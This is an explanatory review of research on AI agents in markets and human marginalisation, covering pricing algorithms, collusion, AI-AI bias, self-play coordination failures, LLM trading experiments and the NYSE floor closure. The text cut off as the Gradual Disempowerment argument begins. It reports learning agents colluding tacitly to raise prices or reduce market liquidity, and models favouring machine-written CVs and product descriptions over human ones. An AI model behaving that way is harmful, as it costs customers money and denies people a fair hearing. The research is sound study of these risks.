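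Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. After apparently adopting the software, stations with competitors nearby earned higher margins, but stations without them did not. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition, and it would be hard to explain if the software only estimated demand better.

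Collusion between traders looks different, because speculators compete through how much they trade. A speculator who knows a share is underpriced wants to buy a lot of it, but heavy buying pushes the price up and cuts the profit for everyone with the same information. A cartel would therefore buy more slowly. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), learning agents did this without agreement or intent.

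Trading agents in a simulated market reached collusive outcomes in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, agents learned to hold back because aggressive trading set off retaliation. When there was a lot, aggressive trades sometimes lost money by bad luck, and agents that then gave the strategy a low rating stopped trying it. Goldstein calls the first result “artificial intelligence” and the second “artificial stupidity”. With a moderate amount of random trading, the agents did not reach a collusive outcome. Both types of collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative, so other participants could lose even though no agent had singled them out.

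### When people undercut the agents

All of these simulated agents face other agents. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) examines what happens when some sellers set their prices by hand. In its model, *N* sellers repeatedly choose a price between 0 and 1 for identical goods that cost nothing to make. The cheapest seller gets all the customers. A fully competitive price is close to 0, and a perfect cartel would charge 1.

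The agents use strategies that none of them could improve on alone, including threats to retaliate against price cuts. The human follows a "no-regret" strategy, which means that over time she does about as well as she would have done by always charging the best single price, given what the others charged. A person could roughly meet this fairly modest standard by mostly choosing whatever price had worked best so far and occasionally trying another.

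A single human of this kind can bring the price down a long way. Let *c* be her average profit per round. If she had always charged some price *p*, she would have made *p* in every round in which all the others charged more. Since she has no regret, that can't add up to more than *c* on average, so the others' lowest price can be above *p* in at most a fraction *c*/*p* of the rounds. Adding this up over all prices from 0 to 1 shows that the average market price is at most

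*c* + *c* ln(1/*c*).

Now suppose that she used to be the least profitable seller. The sellers had at most 1 to share between them, so she was making no more than 1/*N*. She can't make more by switching to pricing by hand, or her agent's strategy would not have been the best available. Putting *c* = 1/*N* into the formula gives a maximum of (1 + ln *N*)/*N*:

| Number of sellers | Highest average price with one human |
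|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

The price falls at a similar rate if her profit was no higher than the median. It may hardly fall if she was the most profitable seller, because the agents could have been threatening each other more severely than they threatened her. If *M* sellers price by hand, and *M* is two or more, the average price is at most *M*/*e*ᴹ⁻¹, whoever those sellers are and whatever the agents do. That limit is 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five, however many agents there are.

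This protection for customers disappears if the agents can adapt to the human. In the basic model, the agents are committed to their threats, so they retaliate against a person just as they would against another agent, and this retaliation keeps prices low. Collina and colleagues then let the agents choose new strategies once they know which seller is human and how she sets prices. The agents no longer have to keep the human's profit low, and the price can stay close to 1 with any number of sellers. Recognising a person can therefore make customers pay much more, though the human seller may profit.

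The theorem shows that high prices are possible when agents adapt, but not that agents will reach them. The model also assumes that products are identical and that customers always pick the cheapest offer. Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments consistent with their main result. In two of them, prices rose as more sellers used AI agents. In a third, markets that mixed people and agents had lower prices than all-human markets because the sellers found it hard to coordinate. The evidence from German petrol stations is also consistent with the result, since margins in two-station markets did not rise when only one station had adopted algorithmic pricing.

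### Language models and machine-written offers

Language models can also respond to how an offer is written. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models choose an item more often when another model wrote its description. They used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description. Five models wrote their own versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, so the models would work from the same facts without copying the prose. For the papers, the models received the full text without the abstract.

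The same five models then chose between the human and machine versions, as if recommending a purchase or a paper for a literature review. The prompts did not identify which version was which. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order, because many models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

A preference for machine-written text could simply mean that the text is better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues asked 13 research assistants to make the same choices, with six people for each type of item. The table shows how often people and models chose the machine version:

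| | Written by GPT-4: people | Written by GPT-4: models | Written by GPT-3.5: people | Written by GPT-3.5: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

For products, people usually preferred the description written by a person, while the models usually preferred the one written by a machine. The gap was 11 to 17 points for papers. For films, it was 12 points in one case and zero in the other.

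The models' true preference could be stronger than these figures suggest. Suppose a model picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and chooses the machine version in 90% of the remaining cases. When each pair is shown in both orders, those first-option choices split evenly between the two versions, so the model appears to choose the machine version only 58% of the time. But six people are a weak basis for estimating what people generally prefer, and Laurito and colleagues call their human results preliminary. The models are also at least two generations old.

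### Is it bias against people?

In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, the computer scientist Yu (2025) objected that the models may be responding to style rather than to who wrote the text. He suggested that some of the human descriptions may have been less polished, and that preferring clear, effective writing isn't prejudice.

In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that experts typically wrote the shop descriptions and abstracts, and that they count a preference as bias only if it is stronger than that of human readers. They accepted that style could be the cause, but argued that the harm to people would be the same, since a writing style isn't evidence of a better product. They seem right about the harm, but the cause still affects what people can do about it, because a person can imitate a style or have a model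 rewrite the text.

*Advertising to Agents* (2026) suggests that style alone can strongly influence AI agents' choices. In its experiments, agents chose between software tools, such as weather services, based on short descriptions. Adding several phrases of empty praise raised the share of trials in which an agent picked the praised tool by about 43 percentage points. Agents gave checkable claims no more weight than praise, and praise sometimes led them to choose tools that couldn't do the job. If machine-written product descriptions contain more sales language than human ones, this effect could explain part of the gap that Laurito and colleagues found. People can write sales language too, so a modest seller would lose out to a boastful one even if neither used a model.

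*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data from Laurito and colleagues to test whether models prefer their own writing to other machine-written text, and found no detectable extra preference. One rewritten description should therefore appeal to all five models, and a seller would not need to know which one a customer's assistant used.

The evidence from hiring is more mixed. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common, and had several models write new versions with the same content. The models then judged pairs of CVs. Most strongly preferred their own version to the human one, with a measured bias of 67% to 82% in the major models after controlling for quality. Results were less consistent when models compared their own CVs with those of other models. DeepSeek-V3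 favoured its own over those of two rivals, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no steady preference. The bias against human-written CVs may therefore be largely a general preference for machine-written text.

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to estimate the practical effect. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. If a self-written CV had a 10% chance, one written with the employer's model would have a 12% to 16% chance. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Since a shortlist has a fixed number of places, the applicants who gain displace others, and people who write their own CVs could lose interviews without learning why.

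Laurito and colleagues describe this as a possible tax on people who have to pay for a model's help to get a fair hearing. More speculatively, they suggest that companies might keep the best models for themselves and AI agents might increasingly deal with each other, leaving people out. A person in the first situation can escape the bias by using a model, and may benefit from it, but no longer has that option in the second.

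Simple changes can reduce the bias but don't reliably remove it. Xu and colleagues told models to ignore where a CV came from and judge only its content. Separately, they combined the main model's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures cut the preference for machine-written over human-written CVs by 17% to 63%. A warning was less useful against sales language, changing the choices of only one of five models in *Advertising to Agents*.

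## Why agents trained among agents mispredict people

An agent that is systematically wrong about what people will do can leave them worse off without gaining anything itself, so better prediction could help both.

### When people are a small share of the data

Suppose a seller's agent has to set stock aside before each customer orders. Human customers order 10 units each, and customers who shop through AI agents order 20. The seller's agent can't tell the two groups apart, so it learns to set aside the same amount for everyone, choosing the amount that minimizes its average squared error.

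More generally, let people do *a* and agents do *b*, and let *h* be people's share of all encounters. A single prediction *x* has an average squared error of

*h*(*a* − *x*)² + (1 − *h*)(*b* − *x*)²,

which is smallest when

*x* = *ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*.

The squared error on people is then (1 − *h*)²(*a* − *b*)², while the average over all encounters is *h*(1 − *h*)(*a* − *b*)². In the seller's case the squared gap between people and agents is 100, so the errors below are also percentages of that gap:

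| People's share of customers | Units set aside | Squared error on people | Squared error on agents | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 20% | 18 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 5% | 19.5 | 90.25 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 19.9 | 98.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As people go from half of the customers to a twentieth, the error on them rises from 25% to about 90% of the squared gap, but the average error falls from 25% to under 5%. A company that tracks only the average would conclude that its agent had become five times better. The average error does rise from 9% to 25% as people's share drops from 90% to 50%, so the company would see a warning only while people are still the majority. If badly served people also leave, *h* falls further and the error on those who stay grows.

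The problem goes away if the agent can recognise people. It can then set aside 10 units for a person and 20 for an agent, and be right about both however rare people become. Recognition also creates risks because it lets agents adapt their prices to a human rival.

A designer can instead give human encounters more weight. When people are 5% of customers, counting each of them 19 times brings the prediction back to 15. But this raises the usual measure of error, the average squared error over actual customers, from 4.75 to 25. We can infer the direction of the error from this calculation, but not its size in a real market, where people differ from each other and agents usually have some clues about who they are dealing with.

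### Habits that only agents share

An agent trained by self-play, with copies of itself, meets no people, so *h* is zero. It learns to expect partners who act as it does, and some of its habits are arbitrary. For example, two cooks in a narrow kitchen can walk round it clockwise or anticlockwise, and either works if both go the same way.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, serve the soup in a dish once it cooks, and share the points. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, some in a small population of other agents, and some with a simple imitation of a human player, built from about 16 recorded games between people in each of five kitchens. Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type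 of agent.

Agents trained with the imitation human did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Their overall lead was statistically significant only after the researchers removed 41 games, in many of which participants had mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over self-play agents fell just short of significance.

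In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both, so an agent would wait for soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, the agents would go round in only one direction and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap in scores narrowed because people could learn these habits and work around them. If so, the scores understate the problem, because the humans were doing all the adapting.

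Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where mispredicting people hardly matters. In a purely competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent does even better when a person makes a mistake. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, it expects 3 points and gets 7. When the two players share a score, the agent chooses a plan that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but it gets 1 when the partner does something else. Markets involve both competition and shared interests, since a buyer and a seller compete over the price but both lose if a worthwhile trade falls through.

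People may also want something that the agent's training never rewarded, and training with more partners doesn't help if those partners all pursue the same goal. In a version of the game with tomatoes, onion soup takes fewer moves, so self-play agents make only onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how an agent trained with a pool of such partners spoiled a human partner's plan to make tomato soup.

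### One player against six in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. An attack often needs another player's support, and the two orders must match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must guess what the others will do. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh of the total score, or 14.3%.

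*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, averaging 87% of the points over 26 games. In the full game, the researchers placed a single agent among six copies of another. One of the agents, SearchBot, was built on records of human games:

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
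|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Agent that started from human games, then trained against itself | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

A difference in skill may not fully explain SearchBot's 1.1%, because DORA also did badly against a version of itself trained by the same method from a different random starting point. The two agents seem to have learned incompatible habits. In every pairing, the lone player scored less than an equal share.

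This experiment comes closest of these to a person's position in an environment dominated by agents. The evidence is still indirect, because SearchBot is a program that couldn't learn its opponents' habits from one game to the next, as a person might.

### Keeping agents close to human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty for departing from human habits. Each agent tried to maximise

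expected score − *λ* × (distance from human play),

where the distance compares the agent's choices with those of a program trained to imitate people. If people choose a move with probability *τ*, and the move has an expected score of *Q*, the best compromise is to choose each move in proportion to *τe*^(*Q*/*λ*).

For example, suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more on a scale from 0 to 1. With *λ* = 0.1, the agent chooses B 23% of the time. With *λ* = 0.01, it chooses B almost always. A large *λ* therefore makes the agent choose roughly as people do, while a small one makes it mostly maximize its score.

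The resulting agent, Diplodocus, trained assuming that players were a mixture of types with different values of *λ*. Its training opponents therefore played roughly as people do but made fewer blunders than a pure imitation. In the tournament Diplodocus itself played with a small *λ*, so its planning could account for human habits in others without being limited to those habits itself.

In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one agent and six human players, who didn't know which player was the agent. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%. An agent trained against a model that only imitated people averaged 23%, and DORA averaged 13%, ranking 32nd of the 43 regular participants. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is large. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing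 which agent was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

Starting with human examples was not enough to keep an agent's moves human-like. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained such an agent against itself without the penalty, and its moves became steadily less like people's.

### Replacing human data with variety

Many fields have no large archive of human games, so researchers have also tried training agents with more varied partners and surroundings. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues speculated that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, which people would also use.

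Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that self-play in many computer-generated kitchens helps, but that agents trained this way still form habits of their own. When placed in the same spot holding an onion, some agents went left and others turned to the nearest pot. In a simpler task, two agents had to meet at one of two places. Agents trained only by self-play in varied surroundings did well with familiar partners, but with new partners in new surroundings they scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

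Zhang and colleagues trained six agents to play the cooking game by self-play and saved copies from early, middle and late in their training. Another agent then learned to cook with all of these copies in many kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner's next move. In two kitchens new to it, this agent scored higher with 73 human participants than five earlier types of agent did. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

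The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had never trained on human data. It was more accurate in games that went well, which suggests that skilled players are easier to predict. Beginners may therefore still get the worst predictions. None of the five rivals had learned from human play either, so the experiment doesn't show that variety is better than human data. All the players were making the same soup, so the experiment also couldn't test for the tomato problem.

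### Do language models already know people?

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with far more information about people than DORA did. Language models are also beginning to trade on people's behalf. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*).

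Researchers have mostly tested whether the models act like people, by putting them in laboratory markets first designed for human participants. A model may be able to predict people without acting like them. For example, it may predict that crowds will sometimes bid prices far too high, yet never do so itself. But if an agent predicts that others will act as it does, it will mispredict people wherever its behaviour differs from theirs.

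Early results suggested large differences between models and people. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had 20 copies of a model trade a share that was always worth 14 units, and compared the prices with those in 19 all-human markets. The average human price was typically about 21 units from the true value, while prices in markets of six models from 2024 or earlier were typically only 0.7 to 5 units from it. Most of the models also used less varied strategies than people did. GPT-4o's forecasts of the next price were off by 0.04 units on average, compared with 1.54 for people. However, GPT-4o was forecasting a calm market of its own copies, so its accuracy there is little evidence of how well it would forecast a human bubble.

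Newer models vary much more. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave 15 models a forecasting task in which groups of people had earlier produced large bubbles. Six participants repeatedly forecast the price of an asset worth 60, and the market price is

(average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 193 if everyone forecasts 200, so even a forecast that is far too high nearly comes true. Some models settled on 60, while others produced bubbles much like the human ones.

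When Saxena and colleagues mixed different models, the same set-up sometimes produced stable prices and sometimes repeated bubbles. Advanced models that priced the asset correctly among themselves began to follow trends when other agents did. Following trends could earn them more at the expense of simpler agents, but could also make prices more volatile. A model's behaviour in one population is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another, which is one reason to test agents with people before releasing them.

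In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found familiar human habits in markets of 14 newer models. The models sold shares that had risen and kept those that had fallen, as the Danish day traders did, and they expected recent price changes to continue. But they acted on their stated forecasts much more consistently than human investors in earlier research. A person who expects shares to rise may still not buy any, so an agent that assumed people act on their beliefs as it does would probably overestimate how strongly they react. Ouyang and Sui could also make bubbles larger or smaller by changing the prompt.

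### When sellers know more than buyers

A car mechanic knows whether a car needs a small repair or a large one, but the owner often can't tell, even after the repair. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market with this kind of information gap using GPT-5.1 and compared the results with an earlier human experiment.

Four sellers compete for four customers over 16 rounds. Half of all problems are small and half are large. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. The customer gains 10 if the treatment works. Some markets let customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds (reputation), and some let them see which treatment they received, so that sellers couldn't charge for the expensive one after giving the cheap one (verifiability). The table shows how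 much of the possible gain each market achieved:

| | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 47% | 50% |
| Reputation only | 14% | 78% | 19% |
| Verifiability only | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| Both | 46% | 50% | 35% |

Verifiability clearly helped people, but it hurt the agents when they had no reputations to protect, apparently because the agents acting as customers looked at prices and ignored what sellers stood to gain. When sellers were told to maximise their own earnings, their prices settled at around 3 for the cheap treatment and below 6 for the expensive one. At those prices, sellers lose money on the expensive treatment, so they have a strong incentive not to provide it. The customers bought anyway because the prices were low.

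The agents were also more extreme than people. With neither reputation nor verifiability, human sellers gave the cheap treatment for 73% of large problems. Agents with no stated goal gave it nearly every time, while agents told to care only about fairness gave it in about 2% of cases. The average active seller served about three customers in the agents' market and 1.5 in the human one. Rules based on a study of one market could easily make the other worse.

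GPT-5.1 knew that it was dealing only with other AI agents, and it might treat people differently. Unlike the agents, the human sellers also received a small payment if no customer came.

### A limit that people and models may share

Galanis found a closer resemblance in how well agents work out what others know. In his prediction markets, three agents each received private information about a yes-or-no question and could learn more only by watching each other trade. Their combined information was always enough to answer the question.

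The hardest version resembles the dirty faces puzzle. Ann and Ben can each see the other's face but not their own, and both know that at least one of them is dirty. If Ann sees that Ben is dirty but he doesn't immediately say that he is, she can conclude that she is dirty too, because if he had seen a clean face, he would have known at once that his own was dirty. Each additional person adds another step of reasoning about what someone else is thinking.

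In 1,772 markets, the typical final price implied a probability for the correct answer of almost 100% in the two easiest versions, 73% in a harder one and 50%, no better than chance, in the hardest. Galanis concludes that the agents struggled beyond about two steps of reasoning, much like most human subjects in earlier experiments. More capable models tested in April 2026 did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where they were less often confidently wrong and more often stayed near 50%.

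The agents also planned poorly. They became more honest in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the market were about to close, even when they knew it would run for nine rounds. People and models may therefore both plan poorly but make different mistakes.

These results suggest that learning from human text makes models behave like people in some ways, but not reliably enough to substitute for them. How closely a model's behavior resembles people's depends on the model, its instructions and the other agents it meets. None of these studies put people and language models in the same market, so how well these models predict the people they trade with is still largely unmeasured.

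### What people expect from machines

People can also be wrong about machines, and their expectations can move prices even when no machine is trading. Farjam and Kirchkamp tested this in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2018) with groups of six traders in Jena, all men and mostly students. Each share paid an average dividend of 24 units in each of 15 rounds, so it was worth 360 at the start and 24 less after each round.

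In 12 of the markets, participants knew that everyone was human. In another 12, they thought a trading program might be taking part, but none was. The researchers described the program only through a word cloud, made from what earlier participants said they would expect of a trading program. Everyone saw the same word cloud, so the two groups differed only in whether they thought a program might be present.

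Bubbles were smaller when participants thought a program might be trading. Farjam and Kirchkamp put the odds that this difference was real at 20,000 to 1. Afterwards, 13 of the 72 people in these markets wrongly believed that a program had taken part. Participants may have traded more carefully because they expected a program to be more rational than a person, or they may have found trading against a machine less exciting. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

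The effect may not be general, since a similar announcement in an experiment by Angerer and colleagues made no significant difference. In the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, bubbles also didn't shrink when participants could launch robots themselves. Those markets had early flash crashes and price surges, which didn't occur when people traded only by hand.

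Whether people are right to distrust an AI agent can depend on instructions they never see. Erlei and Meub cite an earlier experiment in which human customers trusted language-model sellers less than human ones when they couldn't see the model's objective. In the simulated repair market, that distrust would have been justified for agents with no stated goal but badly mistaken for those told to be fair.

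Like the seller's agent, people who learn from experience come to expect the behavior they encounter most often. Someone who deals with agents 95% of the time, and can't tell them from people, will expect everyone to act like an agent, so most of their errors will be about other people.

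## How people leave or lose influence

People who keep getting bad prices or bad predictions may stop taking part. Others lose their place for reasons unrelated to how agents treat them. Both are examples of marginalisation, which can happen without people losing money. In markets, it takes at least four forms: people leave by choice, rising costs push them out, software replaces them at work, or they stay but no longer affect what happens.

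Leaving a market by choice can make a person better off. Suppose a woman owns $20,000 of shares, replaces all of them ten times a year, and pays 0.2% in trading costs each time. She spends $400 a year. An index fund that charges 0.1% would cost her $20, so unless she picks shares better than average, she gains $380 a year by switching. But she no longer influences the share price of any particular company, and the fund's managers vote at shareholder meetings in her place.

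Rising costs push out people who would have liked to stay. In 2012 CME Group, which runs Chicago's futures exchanges, opened a data centre from which anyone could connect to its electronic market for a fee. Traders now had to pay for a computer connection there to be close to the market, and floor traders who couldn't afford to compete that way lost much of the advantage of membership. Nearly 4,000 traders sought more than $2 billion in damages, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Old-School Floor Traders Take on CME Group in Landmark Chicago Trial*. They argued that CME had broken its contract with them and eroded the value of their memberships. In July 2025 a jury found that CME had not broken the contract, according to *CME Wins Complete Defense Verdict in Breach of Contract Case* (2025) by Skadden, CME's law firm, but the verdict did not settle whether the traders were worse off.

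When software replaces people at work, the gains and losses fall on different people. A broker who carries orders across an exchange floor loses their job when customers can send orders directly to the exchange's computer, but the customers may pay less.

Chicago's grain pit traders stayed but lost influence. In 2012 they sued CME over its decision to count electronic trades when setting settlement prices, the official end-of-day prices. If the last pit trades average $7.00 a bushel, the last electronic trades average $7.10, and the exchange weights them by volume, a pit with 10% of the volume brings the official price down to $7.09, only one cent below the electronic average. The traders said the change would put them out of business. They dropped the case in September 2014 without payment, according to Reuters' *Pit traders abandon lawsuit against CME over grain rules* (2014).

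Departure figures alone rarely distinguish between these forms. The 18% drop in India's active derivatives traders, for instance, could include people who were glad to stop and people who could no longer afford to trade.

### When bad service drives people away

If an agent serves a group badly and some people in the group leave, the agent has less data about the group and may serve those who remain even worse. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies this loop in services that regularly retrain a model on data from their current users. For example, a speech recogniser might make more mistakes with non-native speakers. If some of them stop using it, the next version learns from fewer recordings of non-native speakers.

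In their model, the size of a group in the next round is

(current users) × (fraction who stay) + (newcomers),

and the fraction who stay falls as the group's average error rises.

The seller's agent that couldn't tell people from agents shows how the loop could work in a mixed population. Its squared error on people was (1 − *h*)² of the squared gap between people and agents, where *h* is people's share of customers. Suppose there are 50 people and 50 agents, and that 0.4 × (1 − *h*)² of the people leave each round:

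| Rounds completed | People left | People's share | Fraction of people who leave next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 45 | 47% | 11% |
| 2 | 40 | 44% | 12% |
| 3 | 35 | 41% | 14% |
| 5 | 26 | 34% | 18% |
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 31% |

If the service had stayed as it was at the start, 10% of the remaining people would have left each round, and about 17 would have been left after ten rounds. Worsening service therefore explains about ten of the 43 departures, and the original bad service explains the rest.

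The example assumes that agents never leave, that nobody new arrives, that the seller retrains after every round, and that people leave only because of errors and have somewhere else to go. If five new people arrived each round, the number of people would stay at 50, but with four it would fall to about 19 before settling. The loop also stops if the seller's agent learns to recognise people. If people have nowhere else to go, they stay and put up with the bad service.

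Newcomers don't always prevent the loop, even when two groups start out equal. In another of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, one group wants the model to answer −1 and the other wants +1. The model answers with the average, 0, so everyone's squared error is 1. The share of each group that stays is *e* to the power of minus the squared error, or about 37%, and equal numbers of newcomers join both groups. If chance makes one group 1% larger and the other 1% smaller, the average moves to 0.01 in the larger group's direction. The larger group then gets slightly better answers, and slightly more of it stays. After one round, the imbalance has grown from 1% to 1.1%, and it keeps growing until the model mostly serves one group.

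Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to train the model mainly on the cases with the largest errors, which doesn't require knowing which users belong to which group. They tested it on an autocomplete system with 1,000 online workers, who retyped tweets written in either African-American or standard American English. Among workers who retyped the African-American English tweets, the proportion willing to keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Among the others, it fell slightly.

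The workers said only whether they would continue, and the researchers simulated the later rounds. The remedy is also vulnerable to bad data, since data from deliberate saboteurs can look like data from a badly served minority. In finance, the loop seems most relevant to services such as a broker's AI assistant. A program that trades against people learns from its profits, and if it makes money from their mistakes, it earns less when they leave.

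### Floor and pit traders

The number of floor brokers on the New York Stock Exchange fell from about 2,000 to a few hundred in a few decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). By early 2020, about 80% of the exchange's volume was electronic. The specialists became "designated market makers", who still have a duty to support orderly trading but now work partly by hand and partly through software. Little US futures trading was left in the pits by 2016–18.

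These figures show how many places on the trading floor disappeared, but not what happened to the people, some of whom may have moved to trading on screen. Technology was also not the only cause. Mahoney and Rauterberg argue in *The Regulation of Trading Markets* that regulation also had an important effect on how US share trading is organised.

A rule helps keep the remaining New York floor brokers in business. At 4 p.m. the exchange holds a closing auction, which sets the official price that index funds and many others use. In 2020 most investors had to send their auction orders by 3:50, but floor brokers could enter, change or cancel orders called D-Orders until ten seconds before the close. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, estimated that D-Order fees brought the exchange an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018. Only floor brokers can submit D-Orders for the close, and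 use of these orders was growing in 2023, according to Bazinas (2023), in *The shifting dynamics of the NYSE Closing Auction*. The rule still requires a person, but Lichoulas (2025), in *NYSE Closing Auction*, reports that since August 2025 the brokers have entered D-Orders through software that automates the task.

### What happened when the New York floor closed

The pandemic made it possible to test whether the people on the floor still improved the market. NYSE announced on 18 March 2020 that it would close the floor, and did so on 23 March. Electronic trading continued, and the designated market makers worked remotely, but floor brokers could not trade.

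*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compares NYSE shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, which had no floor to close. As in the study of NYSE's 2003 quoting software, the comparison group shows what was happening across the market, in this case during the disruption of the pandemic. Suppose spreads rise from 10 to 16 basis points on the NYSE shares and from 10 to 15 on the Nasdaq shares. The pandemic presumably explains the five-point rise in both groups, which leaves one point to attribute to the floor closure.

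Pricing errors on the NYSE shares rose by 2% to 6% relative to the Nasdaq shares, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023), and proportional spreads rose by 11%, according to Rearick, in *Human Stock Traders Still Have an Edge Over Robots at the NYSE*. If a spread is normally two cents, an 11% rise adds about 11 cents to the cost of buying 100 shares and about $1,100 to the cost of buying a million. Roesch told Rearick that the closure mostly affected large institutions and other frequent traders.

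In the 2020 working paper, which Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* quotes at length, the effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions. Brogaard and colleagues suggested that setting prices is least routine at those times, and so hardest to automate. For the final version they also used the floor's two partial reopenings:

| Date in 2020 | Who returned | What was still missing |
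|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A reduced number of floor brokers, with D-Orders | Market makers in person; auctions remained electronic |
| 17 June | Some market makers, who could run auctions by hand | Market makers could not accept spoken bids and offers |

NYSE (2020) described the May reopening, and Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020) described the one in June. Different people and activities came back each time, so the researchers could look for clues about which mattered. They concluded that meeting in person helps people pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch also pointed out that customers can give a floor broker some discretion over how to carry out an order.

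The main counter-evidence is Hu and Murphy's finding that the closing auction improved while the floor was shut. Before the auction, the exchange publishes running estimates of the closing price and volume. Until 3:55 these left out floor brokers' orders, so most investors had to commit to their orders without knowing how much the brokers wanted to trade. During the closure, the volume already matched at 3:55 rose from 56% to 84% of the final total, and the error in the estimated price shrank by about 31%. Both changes reversed when the brokers returned. The later, published version of their paper, *Vestigial Tails?*, adds that prices set in NYSE's closing auction are more likely to reverse afterwards than those set in Nasdaq's.

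Brokers could have improved trading during the day while their privileges made the auction worse. Hu and Murphy suggest that the privileges may partly subsidise firms that also have to post narrow spreads all day. But the closure removed the brokers and their special orders together, so comparing open and closed periods can't fully separate the effect of human skill from the advantage the rules gave them. The closure also did not show how the exchange would run without any people, because the market makers kept working from elsewhere.

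The comparison with Nasdaq is also limited because the pandemic may have affected the many older companies listed on NYSE, such as Boeing and Coca-Cola, differently from similar-looking companies on Nasdaq. NYSE also has a commercial interest in the answer, and it cites the study by Brogaard and colleagues as support for its floor. The closure did not significantly reduce the exchange's market share, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*. That could mean customers didn't miss the floor much, but those who wanted to trade in the closing auction for NYSE shares had nowhere else to go.

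The study is still good evidence that a small human minority can add something useful to a mostly automated market. But being useful doesn't guarantee that the minority will survive, because an exchange could accept slightly wider spreads if its trading floor cost more to run than it brought in.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Floor traders lost their place once exchanges could manage without most of them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to people in general, through ordinary competition and without any AI system setting out to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

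1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
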